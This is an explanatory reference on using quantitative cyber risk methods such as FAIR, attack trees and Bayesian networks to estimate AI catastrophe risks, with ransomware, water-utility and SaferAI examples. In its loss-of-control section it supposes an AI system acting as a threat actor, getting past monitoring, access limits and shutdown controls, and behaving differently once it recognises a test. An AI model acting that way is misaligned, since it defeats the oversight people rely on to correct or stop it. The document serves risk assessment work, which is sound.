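# Applying quantitative cyber risk analysis to AI catastrophe scenarios

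## How cyber risk analysts turn a threat into a number

Quantitative cyber risk analysis means estimating how often attacks on computer systems will cause losses and how large those losses will be. Companies use the results to decide which defences are worth their price. The analyst begins with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, by what route and against what defences, and then puts a number on each part. Researchers have recently begun to analyse catastrophes involving AI in the same way. Their scenarios include cyberattacks by criminals using AI, epidemics engineered with AI advice, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them.

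### The terms of the FAIR model

Many analysts work with Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a standard way of splitting cyber risk into frequency and magnitude terms. The definition of risk in the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) is "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss", and the rest of the scheme comes from splitting those two halves further:

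- Expected loss per year = loss event frequency × loss magnitude
- Loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility
- Threat event frequency = contact frequency × probability of action
- Loss magnitude = primary loss + (chance of secondary loss × size of secondary loss)

A hypothetical company is worried about ransomware, software that criminals use to encrypt a victim's files so they can demand money to unlock them. The loss event is the harmful outcome the analyst wants to estimate, defined so that observers would agree on whether it happened. In this example, the loss event is "a gang encrypts the company's main servers and halts its business for at least a day".

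Suppose gangs are in a position to attack a company's network 60 times a year (the contact frequency). They go ahead one time in five (the probability of action), which makes 12 attempts a year (the threat event frequency). If 5% of those attempts end in a loss event (the susceptibility), the company has an average of 0.6 loss events a year. If each costs $2 million, the company can expect to lose an average of $1.2 million a year.

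A human attacker chooses whether to act, unlike a tornado, which always acts on a house it reaches. The FAIR Institute derives the probability of action from what the attacker expects to gain, how much effort the attack seems to need and how risky it looks. Better defences can therefore lower both the probability that an attacker acts and the probability that the attack succeeds.

Analysts can estimate susceptibility from records by dividing past successful attacks by past attempts. Where no records exist, they compare the attackers' capability with the resistance of the defences. The Open Group, a consortium that publishes technology standards, defines susceptibility in its *Risk Taxonomy* (2021) as the probability that capability exceeds resistance, both measured in percentiles. A password rule that stops 80% of all attackers has a resistance of 80. If the gangs interested in a company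 range evenly from the 50th to the 100th percentile of skill, two in five can beat the rule, so susceptibility is 40%. Older texts call this term vulnerability, but version 3.0 of the model dropped that word, according to the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Standards Update*.

The percentile scale is awkward for studying AI because it ranks attackers against each other. A tool that improved every attacker equally would leave all the capability scores unchanged. The analyst would have to enter the improvement as a fall in resistance, even though the defences were the same.

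Analysts divide the magnitude of a loss into primary and secondary loss. Primary loss comes directly from the event and includes idle staff, the response team's hours and new machines. Secondary loss comes from other people's reactions, such as lawsuits, fines and departing customers, and it does not always occur. The invented company's $2 million might consist of $1.2 million in primary loss plus a 40% chance of $2 million in secondary loss, which adds $0.8 million on average.

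The choice of whose losses to count matters a good deal when analyzing catastrophes. The Open Group measures loss in money from the perspective of one "primary stakeholder", the owner of the damaged asset, so harm to customers counts only if they make the owner pay for it. This suits a company's budget but would be a strange way to count the harm from an epidemic, nearly all of which falls on people with no connection to the owner of the system or laboratory involved. The FAIR Institute allows non-financial units, and an analyst of AI catastrophes can keep the same structure while counting deaths or dollars lost by society as a whole.

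Analysts don't have to estimate every term. The Open Group's companion standard, *Risk Analysis* (2021), advises estimating as high in the hierarchy as good data permit. A company that has suffered a dozen ransomware events can estimate loss event frequency directly and ignore the terms beneath it. If the loss event has never happened, the analyst must estimate the lower terms, which may have better evidence.

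### Attack trees

The example gave no basis for its 5%. To justify a figure like that, an analyst can lay out the ways an attack might succeed, commonly in an attack tree. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, put the attacker's goal at the top and broke it into sub-goals. The attacker needs only one of the sub-goals under an OR node, but all of those under an AND node. In Schneier's example, a thief who wants to open a safe has an OR node of options, which are to pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for someone to install it badly. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND node, because the thief must both listen in on the owner and get the owner to say the numbers.

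An analyst then gives each lowest node a value and works upward. Schneier did this with costs, giving an OR node the cost of its cheapest branch and an AND node the total cost of its branches. He also listed the probability of success as a possible value. Under the ordinary rules of probability, the analyst multiplies the probabilities at an AND node, provided each one is the chance of success given that the other steps have worked. At an OR node, the analyst multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the result from one.

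A small tree for the ransomware case looks like this:

- Encrypt the servers and halt the business (AND): 5%
  - Get into the network (OR): 40%
    - Trick an employee with a fraudulent email: 25%
    - Log in with a stolen password: 20%
  - Gain an administrator's powers: 50%
  - Destroy the backups before anyone notices: 25%

The OR node is 1 − (0.75 × 0.80) = 0.40, and the AND node is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.05. The OR calculation assumes that the gang tries both routes and that they fail independently. If the employees who fall for fraudulent emails are also the ones who reuse passwords, the two routes will tend to work or fail together, and the chance of getting in will be closer to 25% than 40%.

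A tree is useful for comparing defences. Suppose the company issues security keys that cut the stolen-password route from 20% to 2%. The gang can still use email, so the chance of getting in falls only to 26.5%, susceptibility to about 3.3% and the expected loss to roughly $800,000 a year. Suppose the company instead improves its backups so that the gang destroys them half as often. Every successful attack requires destroying the backups, so susceptibility halves to 2.5% and the expected loss falls to $600,000. Better backups would still reduce the loss more if the company had 120 attempts a year instead of 12, or if a loss cost $50 million, because those changes scale the expected loss equally under both options.

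*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) counts more than 30 methods that build on diagrams similar to attack trees. These include Bayesian networks, which attach probabilities to variables and to the dependencies between them.

### From single numbers to a curve

Because nobody knows susceptibility exactly, the Open Group asks analysts for a range that they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true value, rather than a single figure such as 5%. Analysts also give a most likely value and a distribution, which describes how probability spreads over the range.

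Suppose the ranges for the invented company are 6 to 24 attempts a year, 2% to 12.5% for susceptibility, and $400,000 to $10 million for the cost of one event. The earlier figures of 12, 5% and $2 million become the medians, so the true value is as likely to be above each one as below it. Each range is lognormal, so the true value is as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it.

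Analysts combine the three terms using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws many random values for each uncertain term and collects the results. Multiplying the three low ends and the three high ends would give a huge and misleading range, since all three terms will rarely be extreme together. Each trial represents one possible year and runs as follows.

1. Draw a number of attempts and a susceptibility from their ranges, and multiply them to get an average rate of loss events.
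2. Draw how many loss events actually occur in a year at that rate. Often there are none.
3. Draw a separate cost for each event and add the costs up.

After many thousands of trials the analyst sorts the simulated years by total loss and counts how many exceed each amount. Plotted, the counts form a loss exceedance curve. For the ranges above, it passes through approximately these points:

| Annual loss greater than | Probability |
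|---|---|
| $0 | 47% |
| $1 million | 40% |
| $5 million | 16% |
| $10 million | 6% |
| $20 million | 1.5% |

In more than half of all years, the company loses nothing. The average annual loss is about $2.5 million, twice the earlier $1.2 million, even though the midpoints of the ranges are the same. The average is higher because the ranges extend further above the midpoints than below them. An event with a best-guess cost of $2 million can cost $10 million, but it can't cost less than zero. An analyst who multiplies three best guesses will therefore usually understate the expected loss. The understatement grows as the ranges widen, and the ranges for catastrophes are very wide.

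The exceedance curve also distinguishes between risks with the same average annual loss. A company that loses $2.5 million every year can budget for it, but one that loses nothing for 99 years and $250 million in the hundredth may not survive. Its directors could see that danger in the curve but not in the average.

For loss events that can happen only once, The Open Group replaces the yearly frequency with a probability over a stated period. An event's yearly frequency can differ from its probability of happening in a year. A steady rate of 0.6 events a year means a 45% chance of at least one event in the year, not 60%, because some years have more than one.

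Even a full curve may not show why a risk is low, so The Open Group has two warning labels for this. A result is "fragile" if attempts are frequent and a single defence stops them, and "unstable" if losses are rare only because hardly anyone tries. The risk from an attack that few people could carry out before AI, and that nobody has built defences against, would be "unstable". An analyst who reported the low number without that label would mislead the reader.

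### Where the method came from

The practice of adding up chains of failures is older than cyber security. Engineers at Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* by Wellock (2021), the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A fault tree uses the same AND and OR logic as an attack tree, but its events are failures such as broken valves and lost power rather than an attacker's actions.

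Nuclear regulators badly needed something like this. A 1957 government study had found that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The only reassurance it offered was a poll of experts, who put the odds at around one in a million per reactor per year. Attempts in the mid-1960s to calculate the odds produced estimates that regulatory staff called useless. One contractor could show only that a major accident would happen no more often than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate ranged from one in a hundred million to one in ten million billion.

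In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to try again with fault trees. His Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, came out in 1975. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes it as the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment. Rasmussen had expected to confirm the one-in-a-million figure, but the 1974 draft put the overall probability of an accident at one in 17,000. Most of the risk came from small pipe breaks, human error and single causes that disabled several safety systems at once. Much less came from the dramatic failures that regulators had planned for.

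Fierce criticism of the study led the NRC to appoint an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. The reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", according to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty, partly because it lacked data and partly because its team could not quantify failures with a common cause. In January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, which had compared reactor accidents with much better measured hazards, and declared the overall risk figure unreliable. Staff could still use the technique to rank accident sequences and compare designs, but not to estimate absolute probabilities of failure without adequate data.

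Two months later, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and mistakes by its operators. The study had identified both as important, and the accident restored its reputation. The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers, but a single accident cannot show whether its headline estimate of one in 17,000 was right.

FAIR appeared roughly three decades after Rasmussen's study. Jack Jones, who devised it, published an introduction in 2005, and The Open Group issued its first version of the taxonomy in 2009. The big difference from reactor safety is that cyber risk involves attackers, who can study a system's defences and look for a way round them.

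### How far practitioners trust it

Shortly before the European Union's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, FAIR was the most common approach to quantifying cyber threats among banks, according to the Risk.net article *Modelling cyber risk*. Many bankers were unconvinced. Rohan Amin, then chief information security officer at JP Morgan, described modelling the loss from a particular cyber event as "at best, a guess". Critics complained that the inputs were guesswork and that the outputs could be no more reliable. One risk manager pointed out that defences fail at their weakest link, so spending more on controls may not reduce losses in proportion, and that a bank with a strong reputation may escape attack even if its defences are poor. Defenders of FAIR answered that it helps a bank decide which threats to deal with first.

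Some of the complaint is out of date, or at least answerable. The FAIR Institute stresses that the model does not require analysts to rely on expert opinion, and *Analyst's Guide to Cyber Risk Data Sources* (Tucker, 2025) matches individual FAIR terms to data sources. For everyday attacks such as fraudulent emails, a large company has years of its own logs. The critics are right about rare events. The Open Group more or less concedes that no method of analysis can make estimates well founded when data are missing because events are rare, although the absence of events is weak evidence about their frequency.

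The company would not necessarily do better without the numbers. A manager who buys backups instead of security keys without estimating the risks has still guessed at the same quantities, but colleagues cannot inspect the guess. The Open Group's advice for settling disputes depends on explicit estimates. Under that advice, two analysts who disagree about loss event frequency break it into its components, find out whether they differ over attempts or susceptibility, and run the model both ways to see whether the difference changes the decision, which it often does not. The NRC's 1979 instructions still seem about right on how far to trust the results, with comparisons deserving more trust than totals.

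### Why people want it for AI

The scenario list in the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) already includes AI agents among the threat actors, alongside criminals and nation states. The Open Group's taxonomy also mentions "artificially intelligent" threat agents, but treats them as extensions of the people who made them. That assumption fails in a loss-of-control scenario.

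The stronger demand comes from how AI developers currently handle catastrophic risk. The leading companies publish safety frameworks that set out when they will add safeguards or hold a model back. Most thresholds in these frameworks concern what a model can do. For example, one OpenAI threshold is the ability to give novices meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats.

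A company can test a model against a threshold of this kind before release, which is a real advantage, but the threshold covers only part of the FAIR formula. Suppose an AI model doubles a ransomware gang's chance of getting into the invented company's network, from 40% to 80%. Susceptibility rises to 10%, and on the original point values the expected loss rises from $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year. If the model also lets less skilled gangs join in, so that attempts triple to 36, the expected loss becomes $7.2 million. A test of whether the model can help someone break into a network would give the same result in both cases. The result would also be the same if the company had installed better backups that halved the expected loss.

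Capability thresholds don't settle whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Regulators in nuclear power and aviation set numerical limits on risk. A regulator could compare an estimate in deaths or dollars per year with such a limit, but not a finding that "the model meaningfully helps novices." Producing that estimate requires judging how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how much harm would follow, for events that in most cases have never occurred. Rasmussen's team faced the same problem with reactor meltdowns in 1972, though it had more data on valves than anyone has on people who would try to start an epidemic.

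## Writing the scenario so that it can be measured

"AI causes a catastrophe" is a much less definite event than a reactor meltdown, which engineers can eventually confirm by inspecting the core for melted fuel. Two people could agree that an AI catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening while one imagines a month-long blackout and the other imagines human extinction. Before estimating anything, an analyst has to replace "AI causes a catastrophe" with a loss event that specifies an actor, a target, a route, a unit of harm and a time horizon.

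### Rewriting a vague sentence

Suppose the worry behind the sentence is that hackers with AI could cut off a city's water. The analyst can tighten it in stages:

1. "AI causes a catastrophe."
2. "Hackers use AI to cut off people's water." The kind of harm is now clear, but an hour of low pressure in one street would count.
3. "Hackers use AI to leave at least 500,000 people without safe tap water for at least seven days." Observers could now agree on whether it had happened.
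4. "A criminal group seeking a ransom uses AI to leave at least 500,000 people without safe tap water for at least seven days." The analyst can now look for records of how many such groups exist and how often they attack utilities.
5. "A criminal group seeking a ransom uses AI to break into the office network of a US water utility, cross to the computers that run its pumps and disable them, leaving at least 500,000 people without safe tap water for at least seven days." The analyst can count the utilities of that size and ask how many of them connect the two networks.
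6. The same sentence with "during 2027" added, and with harm counted in dollars lost by everyone affected, not only by the utility.

The analyst should remove the words "uses AI" from the definition of the loss event. Investigators often can't tell how much AI contributed to an attack, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that public trackers of software flaws seldom record AI's role even when other sources confirm it. If the definition requires AI to have caused the outage, observers will argue about whether the event happened. To account for AI, the analyst instead estimates the same event twice, once for the baseline and once for attackers with AI of a stated ability. The difference between the two estimates is the uplift.

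The baseline needs a definition too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) lets baseline attackers have AI, but assumes it would fail even the easiest test problem used in the analysis.

The water scenario still has gaps. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a well-formed scenario includes the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the barriers that might stop them and the final harm. One condition here is that the utility connects its office network to its pumps. One barrier is staff who can run the pumps by hand, since a utility with enough of them might keep the water flowing even if it lost its computers.

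Precise wording also lets people find out when an estimate was wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute. If analysts forecast ten times more damage and yearly losses stay flat, they know to review the model.

### When the AI system is the attacker

In the water scenario, human criminals use AI as a tool, and every FAIR term keeps its ordinary meaning. In a loss-of-control scenario, the AI system itself is the threat actor, a case that Jackson and colleagues observe FAIR and similar frameworks don't provide for. The right-hand column below extends the terms to this case as far as possible.

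| Term | AI as a human attacker's tool | AI system as the threat actor |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | Times a year attackers are in a position to attack | Times a year an AI system has the access it would need to do the harm |
| Probability of action | Share of those chances that attackers take, given the gain, effort and risk | **No clear counterpart:** nobody knows what the system would treat as gain or risk |
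| Threat event frequency | Number of attackers × attempts each makes in a year | **No clear counterpart:** a thousand copies acting alike could be one attempt or a thousand |
| Threat capability | Skill of the attacker working with AI | Skill of the AI system, for which tests show only a minimum |
| Resistance strength | The target's defences | Monitoring, access limits and shutdown procedures, some of which may rely on AI |
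| Susceptibility | Share of attempts that become loss events | Chance that an attempt gets past those controls |
| Primary loss | Direct harm from one event | Direct harm from one event, but **no clear counterpart** if people never regain control, because the loss has no end |
| Secondary loss | Lawsuits, fines and lost customers | Harm from people's reactions, such as shutting down AI services that hospitals need |
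| Baseline (not a FAIR term) | The same attack without useful AI | **No counterpart:** without AI there is no attacker |

The most serious gap is probably in estimating the probability of action. An analyst can reason about whether a criminal will act from the size of the ransom and the chance of arrest, but for an AI system the analyst has to rely on how often it misbehaves in tests. A system that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

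The missing baseline only prevents the analyst from separating existing risk from the risk that AI adds. All of the risk here comes from AI, so the total is the figure that matters.

"Loss of control" is also not yet a loss event. In an example bow-tie diagram, Touzet and colleagues put it in the middle as the critical event, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The harm, such as an AI system acquiring resources and using them destructively, comes later, and an analyst still has to choose which harm to count and in what unit.

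### Choosing which scenarios to write

Each detail added to the water scenario also excluded other events, so the final version doesn't cover sabotage by a foreign state, a break-in through a supplier's software or a six-day outage. Each rewrite would have lowered the scenario's estimated frequency even though the actual risk of attacks hadn't fallen. Estimating the risk from AI-assisted attacks in general therefore requires several scenarios and a way of choosing them.

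SaferAI, the research organisation behind both Murray papers, starts from the attack, combining lists of actors, targets and attack routes, which it calls vectors. The actors fall into five grades, from amateur hackers to the most capable states. The targets come from official American and British lists of critical infrastructure. For the vectors, the researchers started with a published set of attack categories, but a category such as phishing (fraudulent messages) is only one step in an attack, so they worked with security experts to define whole attacks.

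The methodology paper puts the number of possible combinations at 560. To get down to a workable number, Murray and colleagues favoured attacks with a long historical record and removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and they dropped near-duplicates. Nine scenarios survived:

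- phishing by amateurs
- data theft using bought passwords
- break-ins by brokers who sell the access to other criminals
- floods of traffic that knock a service offline
- ransomware against small companies
- ransomware against large companies
- sabotage of small infrastructure sites
- sabotage of large infrastructure sites
- espionage by a leading state

The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs so that the researchers can see whether AI helps attackers move up to larger, better-defended targets.

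The models showed higher risk with the AI of the time in seven of the nine scenarios, but the team had already discarded the kinds of cyberattack where it expected AI to add little, so the result doesn't mean that AI makes seven in nine kinds worse. The team also preferred attacks with a long record, which biased the selection against new kinds. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues concede this and give an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles with an AI-driven worm as an example of a scenario they might miss. They argued that new kinds of attack would probably make up a small part of the risk over the following twelve months, which was reasonable in December 2025, but that period is now almost over.

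Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the AI system instead. They think it impossible to list every way AI could cause harm, so they search the possibilities systematically using four kinds of "aspect":

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, meaning the access and surroundings that let the system act
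- impact domains, the parts of society or nature that could suffer

The assessor takes one aspect of the system at a time, imagines it at the highest level plausible for that system while holding the others fixed, and asks what harm could result. The assessor considers harm from the system doing something too well and from it failing, and in fuller versions of the assessment also examines aspects in pairs. This can identify scenarios with no attacker, which a list that starts with hackers would miss. For example, an AI system running a water utility's pumps might misread a sensor and contaminate the supply.

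For each scenario, the assessor then picks a severity band and a likelihood band. The six severity bands begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with matching scales for financial losses and other harms. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten, such as "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100", and refer to a stated period, such as one year or five. A grid converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

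Broad bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they hide large differences in risk. A scenario with at least 40,000 deaths and a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 gets level 6, though its expected toll could be anywhere from 40 to 35,000 deaths. A defence that halved the risk would usually leave the level unchanged, so the method couldn't have distinguished between the security keys and the better backups in the earlier ransomware example.

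The summary report also shows the highest level among the scenarios rather than their combined risk. Suppose an assessor finds 50 independent scenarios, each with a 1 in 500 chance of killing at least 3.5 million people. Each one is level 7, so the report shows level 7. The chance that at least one happens is about 9.5%, which would be level 8 on the same grid. A separate tally of the scenarios in each cell does let a careful reader see that there are many.

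SaferAI's researchers write that they had to "sacrifice some breadth for depth", while Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The two approaches work better in sequence than as alternatives. An analyst can search by aspect, use the bands to find the worst scenarios, and then write those out with an actor, target and route in enough detail to compare defences. The broad search takes a lot of expert time, though, and assessors can still fixate on the examples supplied with it.

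### Why a finite list gives a lower bound

Any list of scenarios will leave some out. The expected harm from the missing ones is zero or more, so the total for the listed scenarios either equals the true total or underestimates it. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop raised this concern about many current methods.

Scenarios that look negligible one by one can matter together. Suppose an analyst lists ten independent scenarios, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and misses 200 others that are each a tenth as likely. The missed scenarios together have about a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that year, compared with about 1% for the listed ones.

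Within a scenario, analysts can add a "leak" term to cover routes to success that they haven't modelled. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, so any route they overlooked counts as impossible.

The lower bound holds only if the individual estimates are right and the scenarios don't overlap. An analyst who overestimates the risk of one scenario, or counts the same attack in two scenarios, can end up above the true total. The bound also applies to total risk and not to uplift, because AI helps defenders too and might reduce the risk in the scenarios nobody listed.

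Jackson and colleagues consider a lower bound good enough for finding the dominant pathways or comparing defences, but poorly suited to showing that a system is safe. Suppose a regulator allows an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If the listed scenarios already come to $3 billion, the system is over the limit whatever the missing ones would add. But if they come to $300 million, the regulator has learned very little about whether the system is within the limit.

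An analyst with only a partial list of scenarios can sometimes scale up the estimate. If attacks like the one modelled have caused a third of past ransomware losses, tripling the estimate gives a rough figure for all ransomware losses. This doesn't work for catastrophes that have never happened, because there are no past losses to scale from. There is also no agreed standard for when a list of scenarios is long enough.

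### Five tests before quantifying

The following tests are this reference's own. They are meant to catch scenarios whose numbers would be useless, before anyone spends weeks producing them.

1. The loss event is observable. People who disagree about AI should still be able to agree on whether the event happened. "Society becomes dangerously dependent on AI" fails.

2. Every term has a unit. Attempts need a period, probabilities need a stated condition, and harm needs dollars, deaths or something else that people can count. Loose vocabulary causes trouble here. Many security engineers use "vulnerability" for a flaw in software, while the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Terminology 101* uses it for the percentage of attempts that become loss events.

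3. Every term has evidence or a defensible bound. A bound can come from an absence. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high their frequency can plausibly have been. A failed capability test is weaker evidence, because better prompting or tools might have produced a success.

4. The analyst states how the terms depend on each other. Suppose it's equally likely that AI proves very useful to attackers, giving 40 attempts a year with a 1% success rate, or barely useful, giving 10 attempts with a 0.2% success rate. The average is 0.21 loss events a year. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives only 0.15. A full treatment gets expensive quickly, since five terms have ten pairs and ten terms have 45, as Jackson and colleagues point out. The test therefore asks only that the analyst say which terms move together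 and in which direction that pushes the result.

5. The result is stable enough to change or rank a decision. The analyst varies the inputs across their plausible ranges and checks whether the preferred option stays the same. Two models can disagree widely about annual damage and still put three defences in the same order, and that order may be all a decision-maker needs.

The original sentence, "AI causes a catastrophe", fails every test. The finished water scenario passes the tests for observability and units. Its evidence is mixed, because an analyst can count large utilities and inspect their networks but would need experts to judge how many criminal groups would try. The analyst would also have to state that AI good enough to get a group into the office network would probably help it reach the pumps. Whether the scenario passes the last test depends on the decision it is meant to inform.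 A utility might be able to use an estimate to choose reliably between separating its two networks and training staff to run the pumps by hand, even if that estimate is far too uncertain for a regulator to use in predicting how often cities will lose their water.

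## Drawing the pathway from first step to harm

The completed water scenario describes in one sentence the attackers' route from the utility's office network to its pumps. To estimate susceptibility, the analyst has to turn that sentence into a pathway, the ordered steps that must succeed for an attempt to become a loss event. The structure of the pathway matters as much as the numbers in it, because two analysts who agree on the chance of every step can still differ almost tenfold on the chance of the whole attack.

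### Trees, step lists and networks

Attack trees and fault trees both work down from an outcome to its causes. An analyst can use either to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that bring about the outcome. Touzet and colleagues suggest quantifying these first. The earlier ransomware tree has two, one beginning with a fraudulent email and the other with a stolen password. Both include destroying the backups, which is why improving backups works better than adding security keys in that example.

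An event tree runs forward instead, starting from an initiating event and branching at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. Suppose criminals are already inside the water utility's office network. They have a 20% chance of disabling the pumps, and if they do, there is a 25% chance that staff can't keep the water flowing by hand. The branches end in no outage (80%), a brief disruption (15%) and a week without safe water (5%). An attack tree for the week-long outage would also give 5%, but it would leave out the brief disruptions, which the utility may care about too. Analysts often use an event tree for the sequence together with a fault tree to work out why each safeguard might fail.

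| Structure | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tree | Shows an attacker's alternative routes into a known target | Hard to carry over to other targets |
| Fault tree | Identifies the smallest combinations of failures that cause the harm | Handles shared causes poorly |
| Event tree | Keeps partial failures and their different costs | Gains branches with every safeguard |
| Step list, such as MITRE ATT&CK | Fits many targets and gives analysts a common vocabulary | Contains no probabilities or AND/OR logic |
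| Bayesian network | Represents shared causes and combines data with expert judgement | Can need a great many probabilities |

Researchers don't agree on which structure suits which AI risk. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues warn that groups who model the same scenario with different structures will have trouble comparing their results. A single model can combine structures, though. SaferAI takes its steps from a list, joins some of them with a tree's AND and OR logic, and puts the result inside a Bayesian network.

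### Modelling a whole class of targets

A water utility can draw an attack tree of its own network. SaferAI had a different problem, because each of its nine scenarios covers a whole class of targets, such as all the smaller companies that a ransomware gang might attack. One shortcut would be to draw a tree for a typical network and let it stand for the rest. Murray and colleagues rejected this for three reasons:

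- AI may help an attacker a great deal on one network and hardly at all on another, and a single tree would capture only one of those effects.
- Data on attacks against any particular arrangement of machines are sparse.
- A realistic tree may have more branches than experts could ever estimate, and adding the dependencies between branches would risk fitting the model to noise.

They concluded that attack trees were at the wrong level of abstraction. That seems right for classes of target, but the first two reasons are much weaker for a single utility, whose engineers can inspect the network and pay testers to attack it.

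SaferAI instead used ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. The catalogue separates tactics, which are an attacker's objectives (getting initial access, say, or moving between machines), from techniques, the ways of achieving them. The researchers went through the 14 tactics then listed and kept one in a scenario only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack, so they left out tactics that merely improve an attacker's odds.

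Attackers often use a tactic more than once. For example, a gang may have to move between machines five times before it reaches the backups. SaferAI asked experts for one probability covering every use of a tactic in the attack, which keeps the model small but makes the question harder to answer.

A few tactics can hardly fail once an attack is under way, because a gang that can't find a target or obtain malicious software never starts one. The researchers therefore sometimes set the probability of success for reconnaissance and resource development to 100% and counted failures at those steps as fewer attempts. If AI improves a gang's reconnaissance, an analyst using this method has to represent the benefit as a higher chance of success at later steps, or the model won't include it.

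Where AI would affect a tactic's techniques differently, SaferAI split the tactic into those techniques and combined them using an AND, OR or CHOICE rule. For example, a thief could smuggle data out in ordinary-looking network traffic, with a 40% chance of success, or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, with a 30% chance.

- **AND:** 0.40 × 0.30 = 12%.
- **OR:** 58%, if the thief can try both and they succeed or fail independently.
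- **CHOICE:** either is enough, but the thief can try only one. If half of thieves choose each, the chance is 35%.

According to the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues, CHOICE is the right rule here because a thief who has committed to one method can't risk exposure by trying the other. Using OR instead would overstate the chance by two thirds.

Step lists also change. In April 2026 MITRE split its defence evasion tactic into stealth and defence impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), so anyone reusing SaferAI's models has to decide which of the two an old estimate refers to. A bigger limitation is that biological weapons and loss of control have no equivalent catalogue. Analysts of those risks must write their own lists, which will probably differ from one analyst to another.

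### Why steps that look unlikely can succeed together

When every step must succeed, the chain rule gives the probability of the whole attack:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ means success at the first step, and the vertical bar means "given". For two independent routes, A and B, the OR formula, which is equivalent to the calculation in the ransomware tree, is:

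P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The sum counts twice the cases in which both routes work, so the subtraction removes the duplicate count. Unlike the chain rule, this formula assumes that the events are independent.

Analysts misapply the chain rule when they don't condition each step's probability on the success of the earlier steps. Suppose a pathway has five steps, and an expert who considers each one in isolation gives it a 50% chance of success. Multiplying gives 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. Now suppose a shared factor affects all five steps. Half the time it favours the attacker, and each step has a 90% chance of success. The other half, each step has a 10% chance. Each step still averages 50%, as the expert estimated, but the chain succeeds 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 29.5% of the time.

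| Step | Chance in isolation | Chance given success at all earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |
| **All five** | **3.1%** | **29.5%** |

The right-hand column rises because each success is evidence that the shared factor favours the attacker. An attacker who has passed two steps is very likely to be in the favourable half, and will probably pass the remaining steps too.

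SaferAI asks experts to condition each tactic only on success at the previous one. This is exact if each step can succeed only when all earlier steps have. If an attacker could pass step three without having passed step one, this method loses information. Applying it literally to the example means using 82% for every step after the first, which gives 22.6%. It is safer to ask for the chance of each step given that all earlier steps have succeeded.

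If the five steps were instead alternative routes, any one of which was enough, treating them as independent would give a 96.9% chance of success, while including the shared factor would lower it to 70.5%. An analyst who ignores shared causes therefore tends to understate the risk from long chains and overstate the risk from many routes. A model that contains both chains and alternative routes could be wrong in either direction.

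A step can also make all the later ones harder, as when a noisy break-in alerts the security team. Multiplying the steps' separate chances would then overstate the risk. Separate attempts can also depend on each other. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, an attacker's first 100 phishing messages fail, and the attacker uses those failures to design the next one. A model that treats the attempts as independent and identical will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

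### AI capability as a shared factor

A gang with a capable AI system will probably use it at every step. AI abilities also tend to improve together. Jackson and colleagues point out in the workshop paper that a model good at writing malicious software is probably good at evading detection too. An analyst who doesn't know how capable attackers' AI will be next year is therefore uncertain about every step at once, much as in the five-step example.

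SaferAI partly addresses this by conditioning each step on a benchmark score, which measures how an AI system performs on a fixed set of test tasks. The root of SaferAI's network is the hardest task the AI can complete, and experts estimate each step's chance of success at several levels of that score. The AI's ability varies much less within one level, so multiplying the steps' probabilities is more reasonable.

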